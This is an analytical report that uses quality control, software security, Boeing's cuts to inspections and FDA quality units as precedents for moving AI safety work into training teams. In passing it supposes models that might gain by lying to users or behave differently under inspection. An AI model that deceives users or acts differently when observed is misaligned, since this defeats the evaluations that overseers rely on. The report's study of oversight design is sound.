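# Software security and quality control as precedents for moving AI safety work into training teams

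## What it means to move a specialist's work into production teams

Companies that develop AI models usually employ some people to train the models and others to study whether the models are safe. Suppose the safety group at one company has found a way to make a model admit when it does not know an answer, and the method has worked on several models. The team that trains the company's main model now wants to run the method itself, on every model, with its own engineers and on its own schedule. Somebody has to decide whether the safety group will continue to check the results, whether it will keep the staff and computers it used for the work, and whether it will have the power to hold back a model on which the method has failed.

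In manufacturing quality control and software security, work that had belonged to separate specialists became part of the ordinary job of the people making the product. AI developers are now reorganising in a similar direction. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. Whether the older cases are a guide to the new one depends on exactly what moved in each.

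In this report, a production team makes the product and is responsible for delivering it. It could be a factory line, a software team or a model-training team. A specialist group is separate from the production team and works only on one property of the product, such as its quality, security or safety.

### Five things that can move separately

The technique is the procedure itself, which in the imaginary case consists of some code, some instructions and a set of test questions. The safety group loses nothing by handing it over, since both teams can have a copy. Labour is the time people spend running the procedure and fixing the problems it finds. Expertise, which is harder to hand over, is the ability to see that the procedure has stopped working or never covered some new kind of model, and to invent the next one. Budget means salaries and, in AI, a share of the company's computing time,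 which a safety group needs to test its ideas. Release authority is the right to stop a product from shipping or to approve an exception to a rule.

Microsoft deliberately divided security work between its product teams and a small central team. Under the scheme described in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), product teams worked out how attackers might threaten their software, reviewed the code and did security testing. The resources for this work stayed with the product teams. The central team kept the deeper expertise, set the mandatory steps and taught everyone else. It also carried out a Final Security Review, which every product under the scheme had to undergo before release.

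Release authority is harder to place in that scheme. The review was compulsory, but Lipner and Howard call it "not simply a pass/fail exercise". It was meant to show the product team and top management how well the software would withstand attack. The reviewers certainly had the right to examine the software and report on it, but it is less clear that they could refuse its release.

Work can also move back the other way. Google employs specialists called site reliability engineers to keep its services running. Google's *Introduction* to their work says they may spend at most half their time on operations, meaning tickets, on-call duty and manual tasks. When a team exceeds that limit, Google sends the excess work to the product's developers, who then fix the bugs and answer the pager.

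### Absorption, embedding, a new boss and abolition

Absorption happens when production teams take on a specialist group's techniques or duties as part of their ordinary work. At the imaginary company, the training team's engineers start running the method on every model, and the safety group goes back to research. The technique and the labour have moved to the training team, but the budget and the release authority could belong to any group, so "the training team does safety now" leaves out who controls them.

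Embedding puts specialists inside production teams while they remain specialists. For example, three members of the safety group might sit with the training team for a year and run the method there, while the safety group still hires, evaluates and promotes them. In practice, this differs from absorption because the training team cannot run the method alone if the three leave. Microsoft's "security buddies" were close to this. They were advisers from the central team who each stayed with a product team from planning to release. Their job was to help the product team solve its own problems, so they were not quite doing its security work.

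A change of reporting line alters whom the specialists answer to, and need not change anything else at first. The safety group keeps its people, its computers and its say over releases, but its head now reports to the head of research, who has a launch date to meet. If the two groups disagree about a release, a different person settles it. American factories once made the opposite change, giving inspectors more independence. In *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States-Part 1*, Joseph Juran (1995), a quality engineer with seven decades in the field, recalls that factory inspectors used to work for production supervisors. Factory managers then transferred them to central departments under a chief inspector, despite the supervisors' bitter opposition. Much of the inspection work presumably stayed the same at first.

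Abolition ends the specialist group. The imaginary company dissolves its safety team, two members join the training team and the rest leave. The method keeps running until somebody changes the training code and breaks it, and nobody is responsible for noticing the break. Abolition may follow absorption, once production teams have taken on the work, or it may happen without absorption. It can be hard for outsiders to establish even that a group has gone. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute in which the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

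### How quality and security work moved

Production workers were responsible for quality before specialists were. Craftsmen inspected their own goods, and early factories left quality to the production departments. In the late 19th century, American factories adopted Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", in which engineers planned the work and workers carried out the plans. By Juran's account, output rose but quality suffered, so managers created central inspection departments to restore the balance. These departments grew very large. Around 1928, the Hawthorne Works, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, had 5,200 people in its quality department, out of a workforce of just over 40,000.

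David Garvin, of Harvard Business School, divided the American history into four eras, which the National Research Council's *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997) summarises:

1. In the inspection era, quality was a matter of the errors people found in products after making them.
2. In the statistical control era, manufacturers reduced defects by controlling the processes that produced the goods.
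3. In the quality assurance era, top management took responsibility for quality throughout the organisation.
4. In the strategic management era, companies defined quality from the customer's point of view and built their strategy around it.

In 1924, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed a chart that became the central tool of statistical control. *The History of Quality in Industry* (Kolb and Hoover, 2012) dates the start of the approach to that year. The chart sets limits on the acceptable variation in a measurement, so an operator can see a process drifting and correct it, ideally before it produces a batch of bad parts. Quality assurance owed more to Armand Feigenbaum, who argued in the 1950s for "total quality control". According to *Competing on the Eight Dimensions of Quality* (Garvin, 1987), Feigenbaum thought a manufacturing department could never produce high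 quality in isolation, and he wanted teams from marketing, engineering, purchasing and manufacturing to share the responsibility. Garvin objected that all of this was still defensive, because it protected customers from defects when a company could be competing to please them.

The National Research Council describes the quality assurance era as the time when top management took charge of quality everywhere, but also calls quality in that era "a relatively specialized function, not everyone's responsibility". The first description fits what Feigenbaum proposed. The second fits what Juran saw in American companies at mid-century, where only the quality department had training in quality or put it first. Factory practice probably lagged well behind the ideas, which would make Garvin's scheme a better history of ideas than of factories.

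Practice began to catch up after Japanese competitors took large shares of the American market in the 1960s and 1970s. Juran, in *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States-Part 2*, describes companies extending quality training to every department and level. He wanted to go further and replace Taylor's system altogether, which would require a "transfer of tasks from specialists and supervisors to nonsupervisory workers". This transfer amounts to absorption, and in the versions he describes, workers inspect their own output and may also decide whether a process should keep running, so they gain some authority along with the labour. But in the early 1990s he still described many American companies as separating planning from execution. Even companies that tried to change sometimes taught workers the techniques without giving them the work. Eastman Chemical trained 10,000 people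 in statistical process control, but many of them never had the opportunity to apply it and forgot much of what they had learned.

Software security made a similar move later and in less time. Michael Howard, in Microsoft's *celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), dates Bill Gates's memo making security a company priority to January 2002. The process that Howard and Lipner describe became an integral part of software development at Microsoft in 2004. Google's site reliability engineering began in 2003 with a team of seven, whose manager staffed and ran it as a software engineer would, automating work that system administrators had done by hand. Google kept these specialists in a separate group that divided the work with developers, so this is only partly a case of moving specialist work into production teams.

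DevSecOps, short for development, security and operations, spread the idea to the wider industry. It grew out of DevOps, a movement to get the people who write software and the people who run it to work together, and it became popular in the early 2010s, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024). Security had typically come at the end of development. *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes building it in from the start and throughout instead. The draft calls this a "shift-left" approach, since the work moves earlier on a timeline drawn from left to right.

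In practice, much of the shift consists of automated checks. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the research, describes checks that run each time a developer submits a change and block the change if it fails. Whoever sets the thresholds for these checks therefore holds a small part of the authority over releases.

### The work in AI that might move

A large language model first learns by predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Post-training, the training that follows, shapes how the model behaves, such as whether it follows instructions, what it refuses to do, and how readily it admits a mistake. Much of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims and keep to the limits its developers intend, happens at this stage.

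Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common post-training method. People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something harmful. A tester might ask for help making a weapon, to find out whether the model can provide the instructions and whether it will, or might invent a situation in which the model could gain by lying to its user. When a developer runs such tests on a finished model before release, the tests serve roughly the same purpose as final inspection in a factory.

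### The argument from precedent

The argument for giving such work to training teams, based on what happened in factories and software companies, has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The specialists know that the technique works, and they can teach it.
2. The organisation can count failures soon enough to steer by the count.
3. The product does not behave differently because someone is inspecting it.
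4. Somebody can repair a failure that slips through.
5. The production team gains when failures fall.

Therefore, absorption makes the product safer.

The older industries show why each premise is needed. Specialist work cannot move to production teams unless they are taught how to do it. Microsoft made its engineers take security training every year, partly because few graduates could write secure software and partly because the attacks kept changing. Counting is needed because a team that checks its own work also has to correct itself. Juran held that workers have what he called self-control when they know the goal, can see how the process is performing, and have the means to adjust it.

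Manufacturers have had little reason to write down the premise that a product is the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Measuring a steel bolt doesn't change its diameter, so a measurement taken at the bench is good evidence about the bolt in use.

Repair is for defects that everyone missed. A manufacturer honours the warranty, and a software company issues a patch. In Lipner and Howard's process, the company also reviews each reported flaw to find similar ones and ways to improve the tools that missed it.

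The premise about gain supplies the motive, and it concerns the production team in particular. Companies as a whole had plenty to gain. Garvin cites Juran's 1951 estimate that avoidable quality losses were typically $500 to $1,000 a year for each productive worker. But at the Hawthorne Works in the 1920s, the production departments had orders to meet the schedule, keep productivity high and maintain piecework earnings. To satisfy the premise, a saving on defects has to benefit the people who now do the checking as well as appear in the company's accounts.

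The conclusion concerns only who runs the technique. Someone could accept all five premises and still want the specialist group to keep its budget and its power to stop a release.

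## Deming's case against inspection departments

Much of the case for moving quality work out of specialist departments goes back to the American statistician W. Edwards Deming. American manufacturers took little interest in his methods after the Second World War, when customers were buying whatever they could make. The Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers (JUSE) invited him to Japan in 1950, and the Japanese credit him with a major part in the success of their manufactured goods, according to the University of Texas at Arlington's *Deming's 14 Points*. In *Out of the Crisis*, published in 1986, he reduced his teaching to fourteen points for managers. The third begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, it goes on to say that a company that makes its products well from the start does not need inspection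 "on a mass basis". This still allows some inspection, and how much depends on Deming's reasons for the point.

### Why inspection disappoints

By the time an inspector picks up a part, it is already good or bad, and the company has paid to make it. The inspector can keep a bad part from reaching a customer, but the company then pays again to scrap or repair it, and the machine that made it will keep producing the same share of bad parts. *Inspection is too late*, a Deming Institute commentary by Hunter, objects to using inspection as a filter but accepts it as a source of data about the process, for example to find out whether an attempted improvement worked.

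Deming expected inspectors who check the same work to rely on each other, a problem that Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, calls dilution of responsibility. Adding a second or third inspector may therefore improve quality very little. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* calculates that if one inspector catches 85% of defects, three in a row should miss only 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 of them, and so catch 99.7%. This assumes that the inspectors work independently. If all three relax and each catches only half of the defects that reach them, together they catch 87.5%, hardly more than one careful inspector, for three times the wages.

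Inspectors also disagree with each other, and even slight disagreement can make the measured defect rate unreliable. Deming's *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) considers inspectors who each check 51 items. Suppose the correlation between results from the same inspector is only 0.04, where zero would mean that the choice of inspector makes no difference. The variance of the measured defect rate is then 1 + 50 × 0.04 = 3 times what it would be if a different person checked every item, so a factory could easily mistake a change of inspectors for a change in quality.

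Deming's largest claim was that most defects come from the system, meaning things that only management can change, rather than from workers on the factory floor. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) attributed 85% of the trouble to the system and 15% to causes specific to one worker or machine. By the time of *Out of the Crisis*, the split had become 94% and 6%, according to the Deming Institute. One of the 1975 examples is a small shoe manufacturer whose operators kept having to stop and rethread their sewing machines. The owner blamed careless and inexperienced workers, but every operator on every machine had the same trouble, and a few tests traced it to cheap thread that the owner had bought. The lost machine time had cost hundreds of times what the owner saved on thread. An inspector could have kept rejecting finished shoes without anyone replacing the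 thread.

### Common causes, special causes and the control chart

Deming called the thread a common cause, because it affected everyone on the line. Poor lighting, a hasty design or a meaningless specification would be common causes too. A special cause belongs to one worker, machine or batch, such as a machine with a worn blade. The shoe factory was an easy case. Usually a manager sees only a defect rate that goes up and down, and needs to tell which changes have a special cause. Walter Shewhart's control chart does this by comparing each new figure with the range that chance alone would produce.

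Take a plant that makes steel pins and checks 400 of them a day. Over 20 days it finds 320 defective pins out of 8,000, so the average fraction defective, p, is 0.04. That is the centre line of the chart. If only chance separates one day from another, the daily fraction will scatter around 0.04 with a standard deviation, or sigma, of √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of pins in the daily sample. Here sigma is √(0.04 × 0.96/400), which is 0.0098. The usual limits, as in the University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, lie three sigma on either side of the centre line:

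- upper control limit: 0.04 + 3 × 0.0098 = 0.069
- lower control limit: 0.04 − 3 × 0.0098 = 0.011

Any day with 5 to 27 defective pins is ordinary. About 99.7% of samples from an unchanged process fall inside three-sigma limits, as eCampusOntario explains, so the plant can expect a false alarm on roughly three days in a thousand.

Suppose the plant finds 12 defective pins on Monday and 23 on Tuesday. Both counts are well inside the limits, so the operator probably did nothing wrong, but a manager without the chart would see defects nearly double overnight and ask what the operator did. A count of 31 on Wednesday would be a reason to look for a special cause, which Deming thought the operator could nearly always find. The limits are a compromise between the risk of adjusting a process that is better left alone and the risk of leaving alone one that needs adjusting. They are calculated from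 the plant's own output, not from what customers will accept, so a process can stay inside its limits for years, in what Deming called a state of statistical control, and still produce 4% scrap.

Reacting to ordinary variation makes quality worse. Suppose the machine cuts each pin to a set length plus or minus an independent random error, and the defective 4% are the pins that come out too long or too short. A conscientious operator measures every pin and adjusts the setting to cancel the last error. If one pin comes out a tenth of a millimetre too long, the operator sets the machine a tenth shorter. But that error was random, so the next pin has its own error plus the correction for the previous one. Two independent errors of the same typical size have twice the variance of one, so the lengths now spread about 41% wider. If the errors follow a bell curve and the tolerance is equal in both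 directions, the defective share rises from 4% to nearly 15%.

This is why Deming thought it bad practice to show workers their individual defects once their work was in statistical control. A motor-freight company in the 1975 paper sent its drivers the same letter after every mistake, such as signing for ten cartons and collecting nine, whether it was the driver's first mistake of the year or the fifteenth. At one terminal, 150 drivers had made 617 mistakes in a year, an average of 4.1 each, and the three-sigma calculation put the upper limit at 12. Seven drivers had reached it, and they accounted for 18% of the mistakes. The 102 drivers with four or fewer accounted for 31%, and Deming thought they might have methods worth teaching to the others. He attributed the remaining 51%, from drivers with five to eleven mistakes, to the system.

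On Deming's own reading, the system caused about half of the losses in this example, well short of 85%. The true share may have been larger, because the seven worst drivers had difficult routes or unusually high mileage. The share also depends a good deal on how one divides the groups. Deming offered the 85% as a summary of his experience, and it seems safest to read it as "most".

Even "most" is a problem for a company that wants to make its production workers responsible for quality, because operators who inspect their own shoes still have the cheap thread. Deming criticized managers who blamed everything on the workers as harshly as those who turned quality over to a quality control department, where, he wrote, "the management never knows the difference". He wanted management to take responsibility because only management could change the system, and a company could abolish its inspectors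 without making that change. The 1975 paper mentions a company that reduced its defects by getting rid of eight out of ten inspectors. Deming wrote that this succeeded until the defective products started coming back with claims attached.

### When it pays to inspect everything

*Out of the Crisis* also contains a rule for deciding when to inspect incoming parts, explained in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005). Let k1 be the cost of inspecting one part, k2 the cost of letting a defective part through, and p the fraction of parts that are defective. Inspecting every part costs k1 per part, and inspecting none costs an average of p × k2 per part. Both options also include the same cost of replacing defective parts, so that cost doesn't affect the choice. The company should inspect everything if p is above k1/k2 and nothing if it is below.

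As long as the defect rate p is steady, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none, because the expected saving or loss from inspection is the same for each part. Deming therefore opposed acceptance sampling, in which a company tests a few items from each shipment to decide whether to accept all of it. Baudin (2017) quotes his complaint that the method guarantees that "some customers will get defective products".

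With k1 at $1 and k2 at $100, the break-even point is 1%, and the pin plant's defect rate of 4% is above it. Inspecting all 10,000 pins costs $10,000, while inspecting none costs 400 × $100, or $40,000. If the plant improves its process so that only 0.2% of pins are defective, inspecting none costs $2,000, and inspecting them all wastes money. In the third point, too, the process improves first and mass inspection then becomes unnecessary.

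Deming gives one example in which inspection wasted money and another in which it would have saved money. A television manufacturer was paying 30 cents to test each integrated circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later. Testing would break even if 1% of the circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were. With 60 circuits in a set, the testing wasted almost $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them all.

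If k2 is $1 million, as it might be for a part whose failure can injure someone, the break-even point falls to one in a million. The improved pin plant, which was right to stop inspecting when failures cost less, would save $10,000 by not inspecting 10,000 pins, but the expected 20 failures would cost $20 million. Even if the plant improved another hundredfold, the expected loss from not inspecting would be $200,000. Deming's rule therefore calls for inspecting everything when failures are this expensive, even at a company that has taken all of his advice about its process.

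A company also has to know that its defect rate is below the break-even point. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means checking often enough to be sure that the supplier's process is in statistical control. To be 95% confident that a defect rate is under one in a million, a company has to examine about three million parts and find no defects. A light bulb manufacturer might be able to do that, but a manufacturer of a few hundred aircraft a year can't establish such a low rate by counting defects.

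The rule assumes that the company still tests the finished product before it leaves, and that this test exposes any bad part. So in the television example, k2 is the cost of taking a set apart in the factory. Deming expected the company to test its finished televisions either way, and the only question was whether to test the circuits earlier as well. The $1 million case doesn't meet this assumption, because it applies the rule to a failure in a customer's hands. Inspectors' mistakes are also expensive in that case. At 85% effectiveness, they would miss three of the 20 bad pins, at a cost of $3 million. Where failures cost this much, a company needs both the inspection and the better process.

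Deming allowed exceptions to the third point too. Baudin reports that one was integrated circuit manufacturing, because nobody knew how to build quality into the process, and that this was still true in 2012. Chip makers produce good and bad chips together and sort them with automatic testers. The television manufacturer could presumably skip its own tests because the chip maker had already done this sorting. Another exception was calculations and other paperwork in a bank, where Deming considered mistakes "inevitable but intolerable". Final testing has also continued in industries that adopted the third point. The major car companies adopted it in the 1980s, but even the best of them still test every engine before installing it. Baudin says the main purpose of inspection at these companies changed from filtering out bad units to controlling the process and learning about it.

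### Quality as the job of the people who make the product

Deming's contemporaries mostly thought that responsibility for quality should rest not with a central department but with the line, meaning the managers and workers who make the product. Juran held workers responsible only if they had self-control, his term for having the knowledge and the means to correct their own work. If they lacked it, he considered the defects management's responsibility.

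Kaoru Ishikawa, an engineer who led much of the Japanese quality movement, was blunter. In JUSE's *A Collection of Dr. Ishikawa's Quotes*, he tells companies that the producer, not the inspection department, is responsible for quality assurance. He said that a company that boasts of inspecting everything is virtually declaring that its products include defective ones. In 1950 he coined the slogan "The next process is your customer", which meant that a worker who passed on a bad part was failing the colleague who received it. But he didn't think production could manage alone, and his list of common misunderstandings includes the idea that a company can leave quality control to either the inspection section or the production shops. According to JUSE's *Prof. Ishikawa and Quality Control*, he wanted every rank and department to take part, whereas companies had relied on a small group of specialists.

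Ishikawa's quality circles gave production workers some power over common causes. Each circle had four to eight workers, who studied how their own part of the factory ran and could revise it. Deming counted three million members in Japan by 1975 and described the circles as a partial decentralisation of management's responsibility. The circles therefore did more than spread inspection among the workers. A circle in the shoe factory might have found out about the thread, and might have had enough standing to get it changed.

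Toyota gave its workers a different kind of authority, the power to stop the assembly line. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord beside the line, and a team leader comes to help. If they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line stops. A stoppage is expensive and visible to everyone, which gives managers a strong reason to remove the cause. The expense and visibility also make the practice fragile, because a worker who expects blame will let the car go by. Deming's eighth point is "Drive out fear", and Ishikawa observed that people tend to hide defective parts when they know the boss will be upset.

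Feigenbaum, the advocate of total quality control, saw a different danger in sharing responsibility for quality. People like to quote his line that quality is everybody's job, but Quality Magazine points out that they leave off the rest, that it may therefore become nobody's job. The magazine compares this to a photograph of three professional baseball players looking down at a ball on the ground that they had all gone after and none had caught.

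Feigenbaum's remedy was a central quality function whose staff would specialise only in quality. The other departments would keep their own duties, while the central staff would plan the controls, decide what to measure, and be responsible for making sure that what the company shipped was right. They would also track the company's quality costs, from prevention through inspection to failures. His plan let much of the labour move to the other departments but kept the expertise, and much of the checking, in one place.

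Feigenbaum and Deming could probably have agreed on a small central group that designs the methods and a management that answers for the results, although Deming's fourteenth point, which ends "The transformation is everybody's job", looks like a direct disagreement with Feigenbaum. Deming never argued that a company could do without experts. He thought that competent people at every level know all about their work "except how to improve it", and that improvement needs another kind of knowledge, from inside or outside the company. In his examples, that knowledge usually comes from a statistician. He also wanted managers to learn enough about quality control to judge whether their quality control departments were doing the job, which assumes that those departments exist. Feigenbaum was more worried about what happens when no particular person is responsible for noticing that the work has stopped.

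### Garvin's air conditioners

David Garvin tried to find out which practices go with good quality by studying room air conditioners. Factories in the United States and Japan made them on similar assembly lines, so differences in technology would not explain much. In 1981 and 1982 he visited almost all of the American plants and went to Japan. According to Flower (1990), he also administered hundreds of questionnaires and questioned everyone from line supervisors to chief executives.

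In August 1983, the Christian Science Monitor's *Japan enters as quality competitor in hot US air-conditioner market* reported that the median American producer had 63.5 defects per 100 units coming down the assembly line, while the median Japanese producer had fewer than one. The average American rate of service calls in the first year of warranty was almost 17 times the Japanese rate.

American manufacturers disputed the comparison. An executive at Emerson Quiet Kool said that companies defined defects very differently, and that his own counted paint dots and crooked labels. His objection is fair for the assembly-line figures but much weaker for the service calls, since few people call a repairman about a crooked label. The gap was more than 60 to 1 on the line and about 17 to 1 in customers' homes, as one would expect if some of the American defects were trivial and American plants repaired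 many others before shipping. Inspection and repair probably helped, but the American plants were still far behind.

Most of the differences Garvin found were in daily management. At most Japanese plants, assembly-line supervisors thought quality was management's top priority, while most American supervisors thought the production schedule came first. The Japanese plants reviewed their defect data every day, and the best American company reviewed its data ten times a month. Japanese repair workers' reports were detailed and reached the factory in a week to a month, while American reports were vague and took a month to a year. Garvin told Flower that exhaustive testing did not guarantee higher quality, and that the length of production runs and how a factory handled layoffs and seniority mattered a great deal. When something went wrong on an assembly line, the worker usually lacked the right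 tools, parts or instructions, all of which management controlled.

The study supports Deming on two points, that a company cannot test its way to quality and that most of the causes lie with management. It gives less support for closing the quality department. The plants differed in many ways, so the study cannot show how much any one practice contributed, and no plant removed its inspectors without changing anything else. The Japanese plants also looked at their defects more often than the American ones did, so they still had people finding and counting them. One American company, Belding Products, responded to the competition by creating new quality jobs. Ben Covey, who held one of them, ran the quality circles and had direct access to the president. He told The Christian Science Monitor that the company used to "collect and file" its data on rejects but now reviewed them every day.

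## Aircraft and medicines as tests of removing inspectors

Under Deming's own break-even rule, manufacturers should inspect everything when a single failure is expensive enough, and few failures cost more than an aircraft breaking up in flight or a contaminated injection. Boeing nevertheless began removing inspections from its assembly lines in about 2017. Drug makers have adopted the idea of building quality in, but US law still requires them to have a separate group approve or reject every batch.

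### Boeing's Quality Transformation

Boeing's mechanics build the aircraft, and its quality inspectors check their work, down to the torque on a nut and the size of a drilled hole. *Boeing braces for battle* (Tully, 2024) reports that in November 2018 the company told the machinists' union, which represents both groups, that mechanics would start inspecting much of their own work. Boeing called the whole plan Quality Transformation and the part that removed inspections Verification Optimization. Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, the vice-president of quality who led it, had spent 24 years at car makers, most recently Toyota.

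The plan also included redesigning parts to be easier to build correctly and giving mechanics better tools. On the 787, a mechanic slid an electronic ribbon into the gaps where the wing joins the fuselage. The ribbon measured the gap at each of 120 bolts and sent the figures to the shop that made the shims, the thin pieces that fill the gaps. Inspectors, who had checked most shimming in person, now received the data instead. Bend Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls* (2019) reported that Gonzalez-Beltran expected them to check one part in every 100 or 1,000.

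Boeing argued that waiting for inspectors took time and that they missed defects anyway. Its data showed they were at most 87% effective, but that is weaker support for removing them than it seems. If mechanics leave 100 defects at some step and inspectors catch 87, 13 get through. Without inspectors, mechanics would have to leave 87% fewer defects to get the same result. Boeing's internal figures showed defects per aircraft falling by 20% between 2017 and 2018. Later tests would catch some of the extra defects, but the reduction needed was still much larger than 20%.

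Boeing's better argument was that it chose carefully which inspections to remove. According to the Herald, the company said it was dropping checks only where a process was "stable", meaning inspectors found few defects, and would always keep them for critical safety operations. The union doubted the defect counts. Inspectors told a union meeting that managers had pressed them to get defects fixed without writing them up. The union's newspaper, quoted by GeekWire, accused Boeing of masking defects and then removing inspections where the records showed none. Federal investigators had already confirmed one complaint about unrecorded repairs at the Everett factory, though Gonzalez-Beltran called such cases isolated. If the union was even partly right, some processes looked stable because their defects went unrecorded.

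By the union's count, Boeing removed 3,200 of the 14,300 inspections on each 737 MAX between 2017 and 2019, a cut of 22%. The effect on inspectors' jobs is less clear. Boeing planned to move about 900 of its 3,000 inspectors to other work over two years, including finding the causes of common defects. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote in *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) that the company had eliminated 900 inspectors. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Boeing said there had been "no overall reduction in quality staffing".

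In April 2019, Boeing agreed to let a union committee review the removals and take objections directly to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee filed four complaints in late 2020, covering ten cases in which a mechanic's signature or random sampling had replaced an inspector. The FAA found in May 2021 that Boeing had broken its rules in all ten. According to Tully, the FAA objected that Boeing had given inspection authority to production workers who lacked the right training or certification. In a letter the same year, quoted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the FAA added that a quality organisation that does not witness a test "cannot verify the accuracy of the information collected".

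Better training could resolve the complaint about unqualified workers, and one FAA manager recalled telling Boeing "we don't care who inspects, we just want it inspected". But training wouldn't resolve the concern in the letter, because even a perfectly trained mechanic who reports a result is still the only person who saw it.

Boeing restored the checks on thousands of close-tolerance holes for the rivets that join parts of the aircraft's skin. In May 2021, IAM District 70's *IAM District 751 Sees Critical Inspections Reinstated at Boeing* announced that the company was recalling laid-off inspectors. By early 2024 Boeing had about 3,600 inspectors, 20% more than its pre-pandemic peak, and its head of quality told accident investigators, "We are undoing much of what was done". Some self-inspection remains. Boeing may still assign an inspection to production workers after a risk assessment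 and a second approval. At some plants that make parts and sub-assemblies, workers inspect their own output. The FAA acknowledged that this appeared to be a conflict of interest.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a three-month-old 737 MAX 9 six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The official investigation does not support blaming the accident on Boeing's earlier removal of inspections.

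*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, traces the fault to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. The fuselage arrived there with the plug bolted in place and five faulty rivets beside it. A supplier's mechanic recorded replacing the rivets, but Boeing's quality staff found that someone had "just painted over" them. The supplier then declared the rivets acceptable, and Boeing rejected them again. Independent inspection was working well up to this point. Replacing the rivets required opening the plug, which meant removing four bolts. The plug was open by the morning of 18 September 2023, and somebody closed it the next evening without putting the bolts back.

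Boeing's procedures still required an inspection after a job like this. Whoever did the work normally had to create a removal record, listing the steps for putting the parts back and the inspections to follow. Nobody created one. The inspector who signed off the area on 20 September checked that the paperwork for the rivet repair was complete, and did not look at the aircraft. The NTSB's main findings about how this happened concern four subjects:

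| Subject | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|
| Inspection | No quality inspector checked the closed plug, because there was no removal record. If Boeing had correctly marked which steps to repeat after the rivet repair, someone might have noticed the missing bolts. |
| Records | Whoever opened the plug created no removal record. The instructions for these records were unclear and hard to use, and Boeing had failed to fix known problems with them for at least ten years. |
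| Training and experience | None of the door team on duty when the plug was opened had ever opened one, and no door team member was on duty when it was closed. Boeing's on-the-job training was unstructured, and the company had not assessed the risk of hiring many people new to manufacturing. |
| Oversight | The FAA's audits and records could not pick out repeated failures in one process. Boeing's safety management system was immature, and its guidance on escaped defects paid too little attention to human error. |

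The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for removing parts, and listed the FAA's weak oversight as a contributing factor. None of its 35 findings mentions Verification Optimization or a cancelled inspection. An FAA official told investigators that the earlier cuts "could have been impactful" for quality or safety, but this general opinion doesn't connect the cuts to the plug.

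The process failed at the step that should have called the inspector. The inspection was formally independent, but a production worker had to ask for it, and had to work out when to ask from instructions that ran to more than 50 pages and contained more exceptions than directions. Doubling the number of inspectors would not have fixed this. Michael Graham, a member of the board, doubted that Boeing's systems would have caught this kind of error even with the right paperwork.

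Boeing responded with both prevention and more checking. It designed extra retaining devices for the plug, and workers cannot fit the wall panels over it unless these are engaged. It also put the bolts on cords so that a loose one hangs in plain view, and added inspections at nine critical points in the build. In its account of its quality history, Boeing (2025) encourages workers to "own our work" and lists "tighter inspections" among recent changes.

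### The quality unit in a medicines factory

A medicines company cannot rely on inspection to ensure quality, because many of the tests destroy the product. A standard sterility test takes 20 containers from a large batch. If 1% of the batch is contaminated, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the batch will usually pass. Manufacturers have to rely on the process instead, for example by keeping sealed containers hot enough for long enough to sterilize them. Like Deming, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells manufacturers to build quality in because testing alone cannot ensure it.

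The FDA's rules still require a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels, partly made material and finished medicines (21 CFR 211.22). The unit also has the authority to review production records for errors and to make sure that any it finds are fully investigated. It must approve any procedure that affects the quality of the medicine, so production staff cannot avoid its control by rewriting their own procedures. The unit therefore has full authority over release, which is more than Microsoft's Final Security Review seems to have had.

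The section does not explicitly require the unit to be independent of production, but in its 2006 guidance on quality systems, the FDA expects the two to remain separate. It lets one person do both jobs in very limited circumstances, and then recommends that someone outside production periodically review that person's quality work.

The case for separating inspection from production is strongest when the defect is invisible. A production manager who rejects a batch of injections throws away expensive work and may cause a shortage. If the manager releases a batch that isn't sterile, patients cannot see the problem and a doctor may never connect an infection with the batch, so the manager might never hear about the mistake.

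A separate quality unit can still fail. In late 2022, FDA inspectors visited an Intas Pharmaceuticals factory in Gujarat, India, which supplied about half of the cisplatin, a common cancer drug, used in the United States. They found bags of torn and shredded quality records and learned that an employee had poured acid over some discarded laboratory slips. The FDA faulted the quality unit for losing control of its documents and sent a warning letter in July 2023. The unit had all the required authority, but it could do little with that authority if the records it relied on could disappear. Enforcement also hurt patients, because Intas suspended production and American hospitals had to ration cisplatin in 2023.

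### Inspection as a means and inspection as confirmation

The FDA lets manufacturers skip the sterility test for some medicines that they sterilise with heat in their final containers. The quality unit, which is separate from production, still checks records such as temperature and time to confirm that sterilisation ran correctly before it releases each batch.

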